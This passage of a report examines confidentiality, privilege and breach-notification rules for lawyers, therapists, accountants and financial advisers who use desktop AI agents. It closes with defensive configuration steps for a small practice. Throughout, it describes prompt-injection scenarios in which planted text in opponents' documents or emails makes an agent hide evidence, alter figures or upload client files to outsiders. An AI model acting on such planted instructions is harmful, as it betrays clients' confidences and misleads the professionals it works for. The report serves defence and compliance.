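ABA Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, is the starting point for American guidance on AI. It applies existing rules on competence, confidentiality, communication, supervision, candour and fees to generative AI. On confidentiality, it concentrates on tools that learn from what users enter and might reveal one client's information to somebody else. Before using client information in such a tool, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. That advice does not address injection attacks, which can send a client's file to an outsider.

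State bars have since addressed agents, mostly by applying the same rules. The Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinion* (2025) covers seven existing duties, and its definition of AI includes agentic systems, according to NWSidebar's *Navigating the Ethical Use of AI in Law Practice* (2026). The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) likewise states that AI, including agentic AI, creates no new ethical duties.

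Oregon's opinion, approved in February 2026, deals with public chatbots that recruit and sign up clients. The main risk it identifies with agents is that an agent might send an engagement letter on its own, leading a person to reasonably believe that the lawyer represents them. Oregon advises lawyers to require their own approval before such a system acts. The opinion doesn't mention prompt injection, even though anyone on the internet can type instructions into a public chatbot.

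California has gone furthest in limiting what an agent may do. The State Bar of California's trustees approved the new guidance on 14 May 2026, according to the bar's *Ethics & Technology Resources*. Lawyers must limit an agent's access to email, client files and other firm systems, partly because a badly configured agent could carry information from one client's matter into another's. They must not let an agent send client information outside the firm on its own "without appropriate safeguards and human review". They must also reassess a system periodically, because updates can change what it does.

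The California guidance doesn't mention prompt injection either, but its limit on outgoing data would interrupt most thefts. Complying may be harder than it looks, because very few lawyers review each web search an agent makes, and clicking "approve" is a weak form of human review. Under the guidance, lawyers should also obtain informed consent before putting confidential information into a system that may present material risks to that information's security. Since vendors warn about prompt injection, a cautious California lawyer might ask for that consent before giving an agent access to a client's folder.

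This guidance interprets the rules and doesn't amend them. At the direction of the California Supreme Court, the State Bar of California has also considered changes to the rules, and its *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* sets them out. The proposals would revise the official comments but not the text of the rules, according to Dent (2026) in *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice*.

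The most recent guidance is from New York and Florida. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October, include a separate guideline on agentic AI and "systems authorized to act". Robert (2026) reports in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* that a proposed Florida opinion would bar agents from taking depositions, negotiating claims or doing other work that needs a lawyer's own judgment. The draft warns that an agent told to manage a lawyer's calendar might also read the lawyer's email and record meetings, each with its own risks. A Florida Bar committee was due to vote on the draft in the second week of December, with a final vote likely in the spring.

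In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority's code of conduct requires solicitors to keep clients' affairs confidential unless the law requires or permits disclosure or the client consents. Barristers have a similar core duty. The solicitors' rule does not limit this duty to reasonable efforts, so LLRX's phrase about results fits its wording better than that of Rule 1.6(c). However, the regulator considers how serious a breach is and how the solicitor behaved before deciding whether to act. Solicitors also remain accountable for work done through the people they supervise.

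### Documents from the other side

Unlike most other professionals, lawyers routinely have to read documents sent by their opponents, including evidence handed over before trial, draft contracts, witness statements and settlement offers. An opponent who knows the case can also target an attack better than a stranger could. This makes disclosure more likely, which raises the standard of precautions that counts as reasonable.

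An opponent may gain more by making an agent overlook a document than by stealing one. Suppose a company hands over 20,000 documents, and the other side's lawyer has an agent pick out the relevant ones. Planted text makes the agent reject one damaging email. The lawyer then checks a random 5% of the rejected documents. This is a sensible way to estimate the agent's ordinary error rate, but it has a 95% chance of missing the email. A keyword search for the main names and dates offers some protection, because search software doesn't follow instructions in the text it searches.

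The lawyer's problem in this example is competence. Rule 1.6 isn't involved because no confidential information leaks. California tells lawyers to review all the output they rely on, but a lawyer who reviews a list of selected documents can't tell from it what the agent left out.

Professional rules deter some attackers. A lawyer who plants hidden instructions risks discipline for dishonesty, and the Brazilian labour court fined the two lawyers who tried it. The rules are less of a deterrent to people without a lawyer, such as the man in the Connecticut case. An opposing lawyer may also pass on a client's document without knowing that it contains hidden instructions, so a document from a trusted lawyer can still be unsafe.

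The attacker could be a stranger rather than an opponent. *AI Security & Agentic Risk with Rok Popov Ledinski* (Law What's Next, 2026) summarises a podcast in which Popov Ledinski, a consultant, imagined someone searching LinkedIn for lawyers who say they use Claude Cowork, then emailing them a document with hidden instructions. The attack is hypothetical and depends on the lawyer's agent opening the document. But law firms invite strangers to write to them, and many lawyers now advertise their use of AI.

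### Privilege after a leak

US Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b) protects privileged material that a party discloses by mistake in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency. The privilege survives if three conditions are met:

1. The disclosure was inadvertent.
2. The holder of the privilege took reasonable steps to prevent it.
3. The holder promptly took reasonable steps to correct the error.

The rule would apply if, for example, planted text made an agent include a privileged memo in documents it was preparing for an opponent in a federal case. The lawyer could ask for the memo back. According to the explanatory note to the rule, a party doesn't have to recheck everything it has handed over, but must follow up obvious signs of a mistake. A lawyer who sees an odd upload in the agent's log and does nothing for a month would therefore weaken the claim of privilege. The court can also order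 in advance, under Rule 502(d), that disclosures connected with the case won't waive privilege. Depending on its wording, the order can spare the lawyer an argument about whether the precautions were reasonable.

If a hijacked agent uploads the memo to a stranger's account, the memo has been stolen, not disclosed in a federal proceeding, so Rule 502(b) doesn't directly apply. Under the general law of waiver, the privilege belongs to the client, and a thief ordinarily can't waive it. But courts may consider how well the owner guarded the document. In *Suburban Sew 'N Sweep v. Swiss-Bernina* (1981), one side searched the opposing company's rubbish and found the company's letters to its lawyer. A federal court in Illinois held that the letters were no longer privileged, because the company could have destroyed them before throwing them away.

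An opponent could compare a carelessly configured agent to that rubbish bin. The comparison is weak, because a lawyer who attaches a folder to an agent has not discarded it and expects it to stay private. It is stronger if the vendor had advised against giving the agent such files, or if the lawyer had switched off the approval prompts. A record of the precautions in force on the day would help the lawyer answer this argument and show that the second condition of Rule 502(b) was met.

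If a court finds that privilege survives, it can stop an opponent from using the memo as evidence and may sanction anyone who obtained it improperly. But an opponent who has read the memo will still know the lowest settlement the client would accept.

### What *Heppner* decided

*Heppner* concerned a client's own conversations with an AI system and involved no theft. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to write reports on his possible defence. His lawyers had not suggested this, but he later shared the reports with them. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when it searched his home.

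Judge Rakoff ruled on 17 February 2026 that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine protected Heppner's exchanges with Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, and he considered that enough to defeat the privilege claim. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties. Rakoff found it a closer question whether Heppner was seeking legal advice from Claude, but concluded that he wasn't. The work product claim failed because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents didn't reflect his lawyers' strategy.

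Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) stresses that the ruling doesn't mean using AI automatically destroys privilege. Rakoff suggested that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent, as an outside expert sometimes does. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* (2026) treats these remarks as more interesting than the result. Another ruling, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, protected work product prepared with AI, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner*.

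Heppner's lawyers argued that he had typed information they had given him into Claude. Rakoff answered in a footnote that even if that information was privileged, Heppner had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. An opponent might cite this against a lawyer who gives a desktop agent privileged files, even if no one attacks the agent. The lawyer could reply that Heppner acted alone and under a consumer privacy policy, whereas a law firm uses the agent for the client's case under a contract that restricts what the vendor may do with the files. *Heppner* didn't decide whether those differences would prevent a waiver, so the vendor's terms matter for privilege even though they don't prevent prompt injection.

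The ruling also gives lawyers a reason to talk to clients about how they use AI themselves. Florida's draft would have lawyers warn clients that the prompts, files and chat histories they create with an outside provider may not be privileged.

### Telling the client

Formal Opinion 483 requires lawyers to monitor for breaches, find out what happened, restore their systems and inform clients whose sensitive information was involved. Under the *ABA Data Breach Response Flowchart*, a lawyer deciding whether to notify a client considers whether there is a reasonable possibility of harm to the client's interests, and whether material confidential information was probably involved. The duty to notify can also arise when information is destroyed rather than stolen, or when an event seriously impairs the lawyer's ability to do the work. An agent that deletes a client's records can therefore trigger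 the duty even if it sends nothing out.

The minimum notice to the client is that someone has had unauthorised access to their information, or that the lawyer reasonably suspects it. The lawyer doesn't need proof, which matters because the log of a hijacked agent may show only successful, authorised requests. If the lawyer investigates properly and still can't tell which files the agent sent, the lawyer should tell the client that too.

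A lawyer would not normally have to notify clients of an attack that the agent's safeguards stopped before it touched any client information. A slanted summary is harder to classify, since nobody has taken or destroyed anything. If the lawyer relied on it and gave bad advice, a current client is entitled under the ABA's separate guidance on material errors to know about a mistake that is reasonably likely to harm them.

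Former clients have less protection. In Opinion 483, the ABA's committee declined to find an ethical duty to notify them of a data breach, because no model rule expressly creates one, though data breach laws or a contract may still require notice. An agent with access to a firm's closed files could leak former clients' information. In England and Wales, solicitors must be open with clients when things go wrong, and if a client suffers loss or harm, they must explain fully and promptly what happened.

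## Therapists, accountants and financial advisers: duties and breach notices

Lawyers often have to judge when a leak is serious enough to tell a client. US rules for therapists, accountants and financial advisers are more specific, including deadlines of 30 or 60 days to give notice and a threshold of 500 people. These rules predate desktop agents and do not mention prompt injection. The test is whether someone obtained client information without permission, which can happen through a hijacked agent as easily as through a stolen laptop.

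### Therapists and HIPAA

A therapist's files may hold diagnoses, medication lists, insurance claims and notes on what clients said about their partners or parents. Unlike a stolen account number, which a bank can replace, this information can't be made secret again once it is exposed.

The main US law for therapists is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It covers healthcare providers who carry out certain transactions electronically, such as insurance claims. A therapist who accepts only private payment may fall outside HIPAA, but still owes clients confidentiality under state law and licensing rules.

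HIPAA's Privacy Rule limits who may use or receive identifiable health information. For many purposes other than treatment, it allows only the minimum necessary information to be used or shared. A therapist who gives an agent every client's file to prepare one insurance claim would have trouble meeting that standard.

The Security Rule protects the integrity and availability of electronic records as well as their confidentiality, so it applies even if a hijacked agent changes a medication dose or deletes a session record without leaking anything. It also requires a risk analysis and a way to record activity in systems that hold health information.

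HIPAA gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes. These notes record or analyse what a client said in a counselling session, and the therapist keeps them separate from the rest of the client's record. Diagnoses, treatment plans, medication details and session times don't count as psychotherapy notes. The therapist who wrote the notes may use them for treatment, but most other uses and disclosures require the client's written authorisation.

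The notes must be kept separate, so an agent told to tidy a client's folder could undermine this protection by merging them into the main record. It is also debatable whether a therapist may send the notes to an AI vendor for a summary without authorisation, since the treatment exception mentions the therapist's "use" but not disclosure. Keeping the notes out of every folder the agent can open avoids both problems.

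In its 2025 guidance on AI, the American Psychological Association asks psychologists to obtain informed consent, protect clients' data and review what AI produces. A client who agrees to AI help with record-keeping may not realise that the agent also reads email from strangers, so the therapist's explanation should cover what the agent can open and send.

### Vendor agreements for health information

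Under HIPAA, a company that handles health information on a therapist's behalf is a "business associate", and the therapist must have a business associate agreement with the company before it receives the information. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) forbids customers without such an agreement from using OpenAI's services with protected health information.

Vendors offer these agreements only on some plans and for some features. Anthropic's Free, Pro, Max and Team plans don't qualify, according to IntuitionLabs' *Is Claude HIPAA Compliant*, so a therapist with an individual Pro subscription can't use Claude Cowork on client records under such an agreement. On an Enterprise plan, the agreement covers Cowork only after the account's primary owner accepts it and then applies a separate HIPAA configuration.

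The next table compares Anthropic's list of covered features with OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality*. OpenAI's eligible products include ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Clinicians and an Enterprise version with a "Regulated Workspace".

| Feature | Anthropic, with the HIPAA configuration | OpenAI, in an eligible workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Office agent running on the user's computer | Covered | Covered |
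| Office agent running in the cloud | Not available | Covered, except for browser use and network access |
| Connected services | Available if switched on, but not covered | Plugins covered, but not necessarily the outside service |
| Controlling the screen | Not available | Covered for Codex on Windows |
| Memory | Covered for Cowork projects | Shared memory covered, "improved memory" not covered |
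| Tasks that start when a message arrives | Not listed | Not covered |

Some of these restrictions also make prompt injection less dangerous. Anthropic's configuration removes screen control, the built-in browser, the tool for fetching web pages and Cowork's "Skip all approvals" mode, so there are fewer ways for hostile text to reach the agent or for client data to get out. But it removes security scanning of skills and plugins too, so the practice has to review them itself.

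A feature covered by Anthropic's business associate agreement (BAA) can still be risky. Anthropic writes, "Covered means only that your BAA applies", and the agreement covers even a Claude Code mode that bypasses permission prompts. It also allows users to process health records with Cowork, although Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* repeats the company's advice to keep sensitive files away from the agent.

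OpenAI's agreement protects health information that Codex sends to OpenAI, but it doesn't apply to Codex running on the customer's own machine or to outside services that Codex contacts. OpenAI makes the customer responsible for checking those. If planted text makes Codex upload a client's notes from the therapist's computer to a stranger, the agreement probably won't cover the upload.

### When a leak counts as a breach under HIPAA

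The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces HIPAA. Under HHS's *Breach Notification Rule*, an impermissible use or disclosure counts as a breach unless the practice shows, through a risk assessment covering at least four factors, a low probability that the information has been compromised.

Suppose a therapist asks an agent to file a batch of referral letters, and planted text in one letter makes it try to send a client's treatment summary to an unknown web address. The therapist would have to consider:

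1. **The information itself, including how easily it identifies someone.** A summary with the client's name and diagnosis weighs heavily towards a breach.
2. **Who used or received it.** An unknown attacker is a much worse recipient than another clinic that also has to follow HIPAA.
3. **Whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it.** A reliable record showing that the network blocked the transfer would be strong evidence that nobody did.
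4. **How far the practice has reduced the risk.** A colleague's written promise to delete a misdirected file may help, but a thief's would not.

According to Ogletree's *No Harm, No Foul No More*, the practice must weigh the factors together as well as separately, and HHS expects it to reach a reasonable conclusion. If the assessment doesn't show a low probability of compromise, the practice must give notice. It can also skip the assessment and notify people straight away.

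Before 2013, HHS's test was whether a leak posed a significant risk of harm to the person. The test is now whether unauthorised people accessed the information or had the opportunity to (Crowell & Moring, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Regulations and Eliminates Risk of Harm Standard*). A therapist therefore can't withhold notice merely because the leak seems unlikely to hurt the client.

HIPAA has exceptions for certain good-faith mistakes by staff and for disclosures to recipients who could not have kept the information. The first might apply if no attacker was involved and an agent opened the wrong client's file, which the therapist then closed. Neither is likely to apply once an attacker has received a file.

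The duty to notify covers only "unsecured" information, which excludes properly encrypted data. But disk encryption gives little protection here. The computer decrypts files for the signed-in user, and the agent reads them with that user's access, so an attacker would receive a readable copy.

After a breach, the practice must notify affected clients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering it. The notice must describe what happened, what kinds of information were involved, how clients can protect themselves and what the practice is doing. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the practice must also notify HHS within the same 60 days. It must report smaller breaches to HHS within 60 days of the end of the calendar year in which it discovered them, so the deadline for those discovered in 2026 is 1 March 2027. If a breach affects more than 500 residents of one state,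 the practice must also notify prominent local media.

### Accountants and tax preparers

A tax preparer's files hold most of what a thief needs to file a false return, including Social Security numbers, income and bank details. Two sections of the Internal Revenue Code penalise preparers who improperly disclose this information, and they differ in the state of mind they require.

Section 7216 makes it a crime to do so "knowingly or recklessly". According to GovInfo's *Internal Revenue Code § 7216*, the maximum penalty is a $1,000 fine and a year in prison, but the fine can reach $100,000 in certain identity theft cases.

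Section 6713 imposes a civil penalty for improper disclosures, even those that are not knowing or reckless, according to the IRS's *Section 7216 Frequently Asked Questions*. The penalty is $250 per disclosure, up to $10,000 a year. For disclosures related to identity theft, it is $1,000 each, up to $50,000 a year.

If an attack makes a preparer's agent leak tax returns, the preparer has probably not disclosed them knowingly, but recklessness is harder to rule out. A preparer who had read the vendor's warnings, attached every client's return, left email connected and switched off approval prompts would be in a weak position. Attaching only one client's folder and blocking outgoing traffic would make the preparer's position much stronger.

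Under section 6713, good intentions wouldn't be a defense, but the preparer could argue that the thief took the information and the preparer didn't "disclose" it. That argument might fail, because the IRS defines disclosure broadly, as making tax return information known to any person in any manner. If it failed and each client's return counted separately, 40 leaked returns would reach the ordinary annual penalty limit.

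In practice, the authorities might not pursue an honest mistake. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2021), an independent office within the IRS, reported that the authorities generally tolerated improper disclosures that were not egregious. But its example was a defective consent form, a much smaller failing than losing a client's tax return.

#### Giving tax files to an AI vendor

A preparer also has to consider sections 7216 and 6713 before using an agent, because sending a client's return to an AI company may itself be a disclosure. The regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Permissible disclosures or uses without consent of the taxpayer* lets preparers share information with certain US contractors without the client's consent. These contractors can help process the return but can't make "substantive determinations", which involve analysing, interpreting or applying the law.

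The regulation seems to allow an agent to sort receipts by date without the client's consent. It may require consent before an agent decides whether an expense is deductible, since in one of its examples a preparer needs consent before asking someone at another firm that question.

Preparers generally need consent to send tax return information outside the United States. In another example, letting a contractor abroad view a return counts as a foreign disclosure even though the file stays on a US server. A preparer should therefore ask the vendor where it stores client data and which countries its staff can view it from.

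Published advice differs on how often preparers need a client's consent. Thomson Reuters' *IRS Circular 230 AI guidance explained* says they generally need signed consent before sharing protected information with any AI tool. The Tax Adviser's *The many implications of Sec. 7216* says some disclosures to outside service providers need no consent. Asking for consent is safer and takes little effort, although it would not authorise a disclosure to an attacker. The form has to name the recipient and describe the data, and it lasts for one year unless the client and preparer agree on another period.

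On 24 June 2026, the IRS Office of Professional Responsibility, which disciplines tax practitioners, published an alert on AI. Stromsem (2026) calls the alert broad and general in *OPR Guidance on Use of AI in Tax Practice*. According to *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI*, from Current Federal Tax Developments, the office tells practitioners to handle client data only with "secure, enterprise-approved AI" and to vet outside tools. Using approved AI and vetting outside tools does not stop prompt injection.

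The alert's instruction to verify facts and calculations is more useful against an altered file. If planted text makes an agent change the income figure in a client's file, nobody has disclosed anything, and sections 7216 and 6713 don't apply. The practitioner must still exercise due diligence when preparing the return, and comparing its figures with the original documents may reveal the change.

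Certified public accountants have a separate duty under the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which generally forbids them to disclose confidential client information without the client's specific consent. The AICPA's tax standards also call for "reasonable efforts to safeguard taxpayer data", as the IRS's *How to Be a Careful WISP(er)* (2025) notes. That wording resembles the lawyers' standard, so accountants should likewise be able to show which precautions they had in place.

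### The Safeguards Rule and the written security plan

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Safeguards Rule applies to "financial institutions", which include tax preparation firms of any size. These institutions must keep a written information security programme, which tax professionals usually call a written information security plan (WISP).

The IRS says a firm should scale the plan to its size and update it when its technology changes. Installing an agent that can read client files is such a change. The IRS also recommends limiting access to personal information to people with a business need for it. For an agent, that means deciding which client folders a task requires before attaching any. IRS Publication 5708 provides a template for small practices.

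A tax preparer without a security plan risks liability under the Safeguards Rule, trouble with malpractice insurance and, if the failure is wilful, professional discipline. Clients can't sue directly under the law behind the rule, but the IRS says they may be able to sue for negligence. A federal court in Georgia accepted the Safeguards Rule as a standard for judging such a claim in litigation over the Equifax data breach.

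Since 13 May 2024, a covered firm has had to notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering that someone acquired unencrypted information about at least 500 consumers without authorisation. The FTC presumes that anyone who accessed the information without authorisation also acquired it, unless the firm has "reliable evidence" that they did not, or could not reasonably have done so. As with HIPAA, disk encryption is little help if the agent was reading decrypted files.

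Even a small practice could reach the threshold, because a preparer who handles 250 joint returns may hold information about 500 consumers. But the rule protects people who obtain services for personal, family or household purposes, so a bookkeeper whose clients are all businesses may fall outside it.

The FTC's rule doesn't require the firm to tell the affected customers, although state law may, according to Constangy's *FTC cyber breach notification rules*. A tax preparer who loses the files of 60 clients might not have to notify the FTC but might still have to write to all 60. The IRS also asks preparers to report stolen client data quickly so that it can watch for fraudulent returns.

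### Financial advisers

A financial adviser's files show what clients own, where they keep it and often who will inherit it. An attacker with the account numbers and the adviser's name could write a convincing request for a transfer.

Which rule applies depends on where the adviser is registered. The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Regulation S-P covers advisers registered with the SEC, along with broker-dealers and investment funds. Advisers who don't have to register with the SEC fall under the FTC's Safeguards Rule. Since advisers managing less than about $100 million usually register with their state, many of the smallest practices must follow the FTC's rule.

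The SEC's 2024 amendments to Regulation S-P have applied to advisers managing at least $1.5 billion since 3 December 2025 and to smaller ones since 3 June 2026 (Sidley, *U.S. SEC Regulation S-P*, 2026). Trade associations asked for more time, but the SEC refused, so every adviser covered by the regulation must now comply. The SEC has said it will make compliance a priority in its examinations (Russ and Connors, *Regulation S-P Amendments*, 2026).

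Each firm needs a written incident response programme, with procedures to assess an incident, contain it and notify customers. The firm must notify affected people as soon as practicable, and no later than 30 days after learning that someone has, or is reasonably likely to have, accessed or used their sensitive information without authorisation. This duty applies even if fewer than 500 people are affected.

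According to Mondaq's *New SEC Cybersecurity Rules Begin to Take Effect*, a firm need not give notice if it investigates and determines that nobody has used the information, or is reasonably likely to use it, in a way that would cause substantial harm or inconvenience. Unlike HIPAA's test, this exception takes likely harm into account. An adviser could probably rely on it if the agent sent a file to another adviser who promptly deleted it, but would find that very hard if the file went to an unknown attacker.

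Firms must also oversee their service providers, including through due diligence and monitoring. These would ordinarily include an AI company that processes customer files. The firm's procedures must ensure that a provider reports unauthorised access to its own customer information systems within 72 hours. This requirement may not help after a prompt injection, because the provider may see only an ordinary session and have nothing to report.

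The same document can fall under different rules depending on who holds it. Section 7216 covers a tax return in a preparer's folder. According to the IRS, a fee-based financial planner who reviews a copy to make a financial plan is ordinarily not a tax return preparer, but Regulation S-P or the Safeguards Rule still requires the planner to protect the copy.

### Data protection law in the EU and UK

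The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart apply to all these professions, and to lawyers. They can also apply to an American practice that offers services to people in the EU or UK.

Both laws define a personal data breach more broadly than the US notice rules do. Their definition covers the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, as well as unauthorised disclosure or access. If planted text makes an agent delete a therapist's session notes or change the bank details on a client's record, that is a breach even if no data left the computer.

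The practice must notify its data protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The 72 hours include weekends, so a practice that confirms a leak at 5 p.m. on Friday has until 5 p.m. on Monday. The practice can send the details in stages. European regulators consider a practice "aware" once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, so the practice can first investigate briefly.

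If the breach is likely to create a high risk for the people concerned, the practice must also tell them without undue delay. Health information gets special protection under both laws, and a leak of therapy notes would normally count as high risk. Even when no notice is due, the practice has to record the breach and what it did in response.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the EU deadline for notifying the regulator of a breach from 72 to 96 hours, and requiring that notice only for high-risk breaches. Until such a change takes effect, the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold apply. The proposal would not change UK law.

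A practice also needs a contract with any vendor that processes personal data on its behalf, and a lawful basis for sending the data abroad.

### Why missing logs make notices wider

Someone who steals a file usually copies it and leaves the original in its folder. To show whether anyone took a file, a practice therefore needs a record of what the agent opened and where it sent data.

Without that record, the practice will struggle to rebut the presumptions in these rules. HIPAA requires the practice to prove that an impermissible disclosure was not a breach, and the FTC requires reliable evidence that unauthorised access didn't lead to acquisition. An empty log satisfies neither requirement, because a theft could have happened without being recorded.

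Suppose a state-registered adviser keeps 800 clients' files in a folder, and planted text hijacks the agent. If a complete log shows that the agent opened only 12 clients' files, the incident is well below the FTC's threshold for reporting a breach. Without a log, the adviser can't rule out that the agent opened all 800, and may have to report a breach affecting every client.

Under Regulation S-P, a firm that can't tell whose information an intruder accessed must notify everyone whose sensitive information was on the affected system. It can leave out only people whose information it reasonably determines the intruder did not access. A firm with poor records could therefore have to notify 800 clients when better records would have shown that only 12 were affected.

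Records from a desktop agent may also be hard to retrieve. When Claude Cowork runs locally, it stores the conversation history on the user's computer, where administrators can't centrally manage it. According to Anthropic, Enterprise administrators can retrieve sessions from the last 30 days. If a therapist's practice discovers a leak after six weeks, its administrators can no longer retrieve the session this way, even though HIPAA's 60-day period has only just started.

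Team and Enterprise customers can also send details of tool calls, file access and approvals to their own monitoring system, but Anthropic says this doesn't replace audit logging for compliance. After a leak through an approved service, like Cowork's in January, a log that records a successful upload but not the account it went to doesn't prove that a client's file stayed with the practice.

### Breach notices compared

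One leak can require several notices. A British therapist's practice might have to tell both its regulator and its clients, and an American tax preparer might have to tell the FTC and also comply with state breach notification law. Every US state has its own such law, and some set shorter deadlines than the federal rules. Sections 7216 and 6713 of the Internal Revenue Code impose penalties but set no deadline for notifying clients.

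| Profession | Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists covered by HIPAA | Breach Notification Rule | Breach of unsecured health information, unless the practice shows a low probability of compromise | Without unreasonable delay, at most 60 days after discovery | Affected clients |
| Therapists covered by HIPAA | Breach Notification Rule | The same, affecting 500 or more people | At most 60 days after discovery | HHS |
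| Therapists covered by HIPAA | Breach Notification Rule | The same, affecting fewer than 500 people | 60 days after the end of the calendar year of discovery | HHS |
| Therapists covered by HIPAA | Breach Notification Rule | The same, affecting more than 500 residents of one state | At most 60 days after discovery | Prominent local media |
| Tax preparers, and advisers not required to register with the SEC | Safeguards Rule | Unauthorised acquisition of unencrypted information about at least 500 consumers | As soon as possible, at most 30 days after discovery | FTC |
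| SEC-registered advisers | Regulation S-P | Actual or reasonably likely unauthorised access to or use of sensitive customer information, unless substantial harm or inconvenience is not reasonably likely | As soon as practicable, at most 30 days after becoming aware | Affected customers |
| Any profession under EU or UK law | EU or UK GDPR | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | Data protection regulator |
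| Any profession under EU or UK law | EU or UK GDPR | Personal data breach likely to create a high risk for people | Without undue delay | Affected people |

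## Putting the precautions together in a small practice

No single precaution stops an agent from both leaking files and distorting them, so a small practice has to combine several. The right combination depends on the task, so before choosing settings, it helps to list what the agent must read, what else it could access and what it has to do.

### A two-person law office

Suppose a two-lawyer office represents a manufacturer that is suing a supplier over faulty parts. The supplier's lawyers send 600 documents, mostly emails, invoices and test reports. The office wants an agent to sort them by date and subject and write a short summary of each. The office keeps all its files on one shared drive and has connected its email to the agent.

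| Question | Answer for this task |
|---|---|
| Which files does the agent need? | The 600 documents |
| What else could it reach on the shared drive? | Settlement advice, draft witness statements, every other client's files |
| What is untrusted content? | All 600 documents, including their file names |
| How could data get out? | Email, a signed-in browser, web searches, commands with network access, cloud sync |
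| Which actions does the task need? | Reading the documents, saving an index and summaries |

The task doesn't involve sending, browsing or deleting, so the lawyers can remove most of the agent's access and lose nothing. They should first check whether a court order or confidentiality agreement restricts who may see the documents, because either may prohibit giving them to an AI company.

The details below are for Claude Cowork, but the steps also suit other agents.

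1. Copy the documents. The lawyers keep the originals where the agent can't reach them and put a copy in a new folder that doesn't sync to the cloud. This protects the originals but doesn't prevent a leak.

2. Keep all other client data out of the folder. A hijacked agent will then find little there that the opponent doesn't already have. But the lawyers' request can also leak. If they ask for anything showing that the supplier knew about the cracks, an attacker who obtains the request learns their theory of the case. A neutral request for dates, people and subjects gives less away. Memory is another gap, because Anthropic lets cloud tasks draw on what Claude remembers from the user's chats, which may concern other clients. The user can turn memory off for a task, but only before sending the first message.

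3. Disconnect email and every other connector, and turn off the browser and screen control. This removes the easiest ways to send a file to a stranger. The agent's built-in web tools remain.

4. Restrict the network. Cowork's network setting doesn't cover web search, web fetch (the tool that opens web pages) or connectors, as Anthropic warns. The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can turn off web search separately. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*, the Team plan is open to groups of two or more and costs $20 per person a month. Web fetch can open only search results and addresses the user has shared, and Anthropic doesn't explain whether an address inside an attached document counts as shared. Network changes apply only to new sessions, so the lawyers should start a new one. The documents still go to Anthropic's servers for processing, and an undiscovered flaw could still let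 data out.

5. Allow drafts only. The agent saves its index and summaries in an output folder, and the lawyers send any messages themselves. They also choose "Manually approve", the mode in which Claude asks before acting. An agent with so few tools should make few requests, so the lawyers have a better chance of noticing an odd one.

6. Work in batches. Planted text in one document can distort the summary of any other document in the same session. Twelve sessions of 50 documents, each with its own folder, would confine that damage to one batch. The drawback is that the agent can't spot connections between batches.

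7. Check the results. There should be 600 entries in the index. The lawyers search the originals for important names, dates and part numbers with ordinary search software, and read every document it finds, whatever the agent's summary says. They also read in full any document they intend to rely on. They could still miss a document that the agent has summarised misleadingly and that contains none of their search terms.

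After these steps, the main remaining danger is that the summaries mislead the lawyers. The lawyers also have to compare the supplier's documents with the client's own account themselves, because the summaries could carry planted text to any other agent that was given them along with the client's file.

### Variants for other professions

When a therapist wants an overview of a year's progress notes, the notes are extremely private but contain little untrusted content, because the therapist wrote them. The therapist can copy them into a folder and leave out referral letters, intake forms and clients' emails, which other people wrote. Replacing names with codes reduces the harm from a leak, though a detailed history can still identify someone. The agent should not have access to psychotherapy notes at all. A therapist covered by HIPAA also needs an eligible plan and a vendor agreement, however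 carefully the files are chosen.

An accountant's year-end files mix the client's ledger with invoices that suppliers wrote. The accountant can give the agent only the invoices and ask for a list of suppliers, dates and amounts, then compare the list with the ledger using spreadsheet formulas. If planted text has changed an amount in the list, it won't match the ledger. The accountant should take bank details from the client's existing supplier records, never from the agent's list.

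The accountant should also keep the agent out of online banking. In July, the Cloud Security Alliance reported that Claude blocked banking sites by default. By September, Claude only asked for permission before using them, according to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026).

An adviser who sends annual review letters may not need to give the agent any client data. The agent can draft the standard wording with blanks for the name, account number and portfolio value, and a word processor's mail merge can fill them in. A letter about one client's circumstances needs that client's figures, so the adviser should use a separate session for each client and leave out fund brochures, because outsiders wrote them.

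An adviser who wants the agent to save drafts in an email account should choose "Blocked" for the tool that sends messages. A newer option, "Always ask", makes Claude ask for approval each time, but the adviser's answer replaces the automated safety check for that tool. The adviser should avoid "Always allow", because in auto mode most tools with that setting run without the adviser's approval or the automated check.

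### What vendors advise and what they advertise

In November 2026, Anthropic was still telling Cowork users to "avoid granting access to local files with sensitive information, like financial documents". Further down the same page, it gives milder advice to "be cautious" about such access, consider a dedicated working folder, keep backups, and approve actions manually when a task involves sensitive files. That last recommendation makes sense only if Anthropic expects some people to use Cowork on sensitive files, so the page is better read as a strong warning than as a ban. Anthropic also tells users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf.

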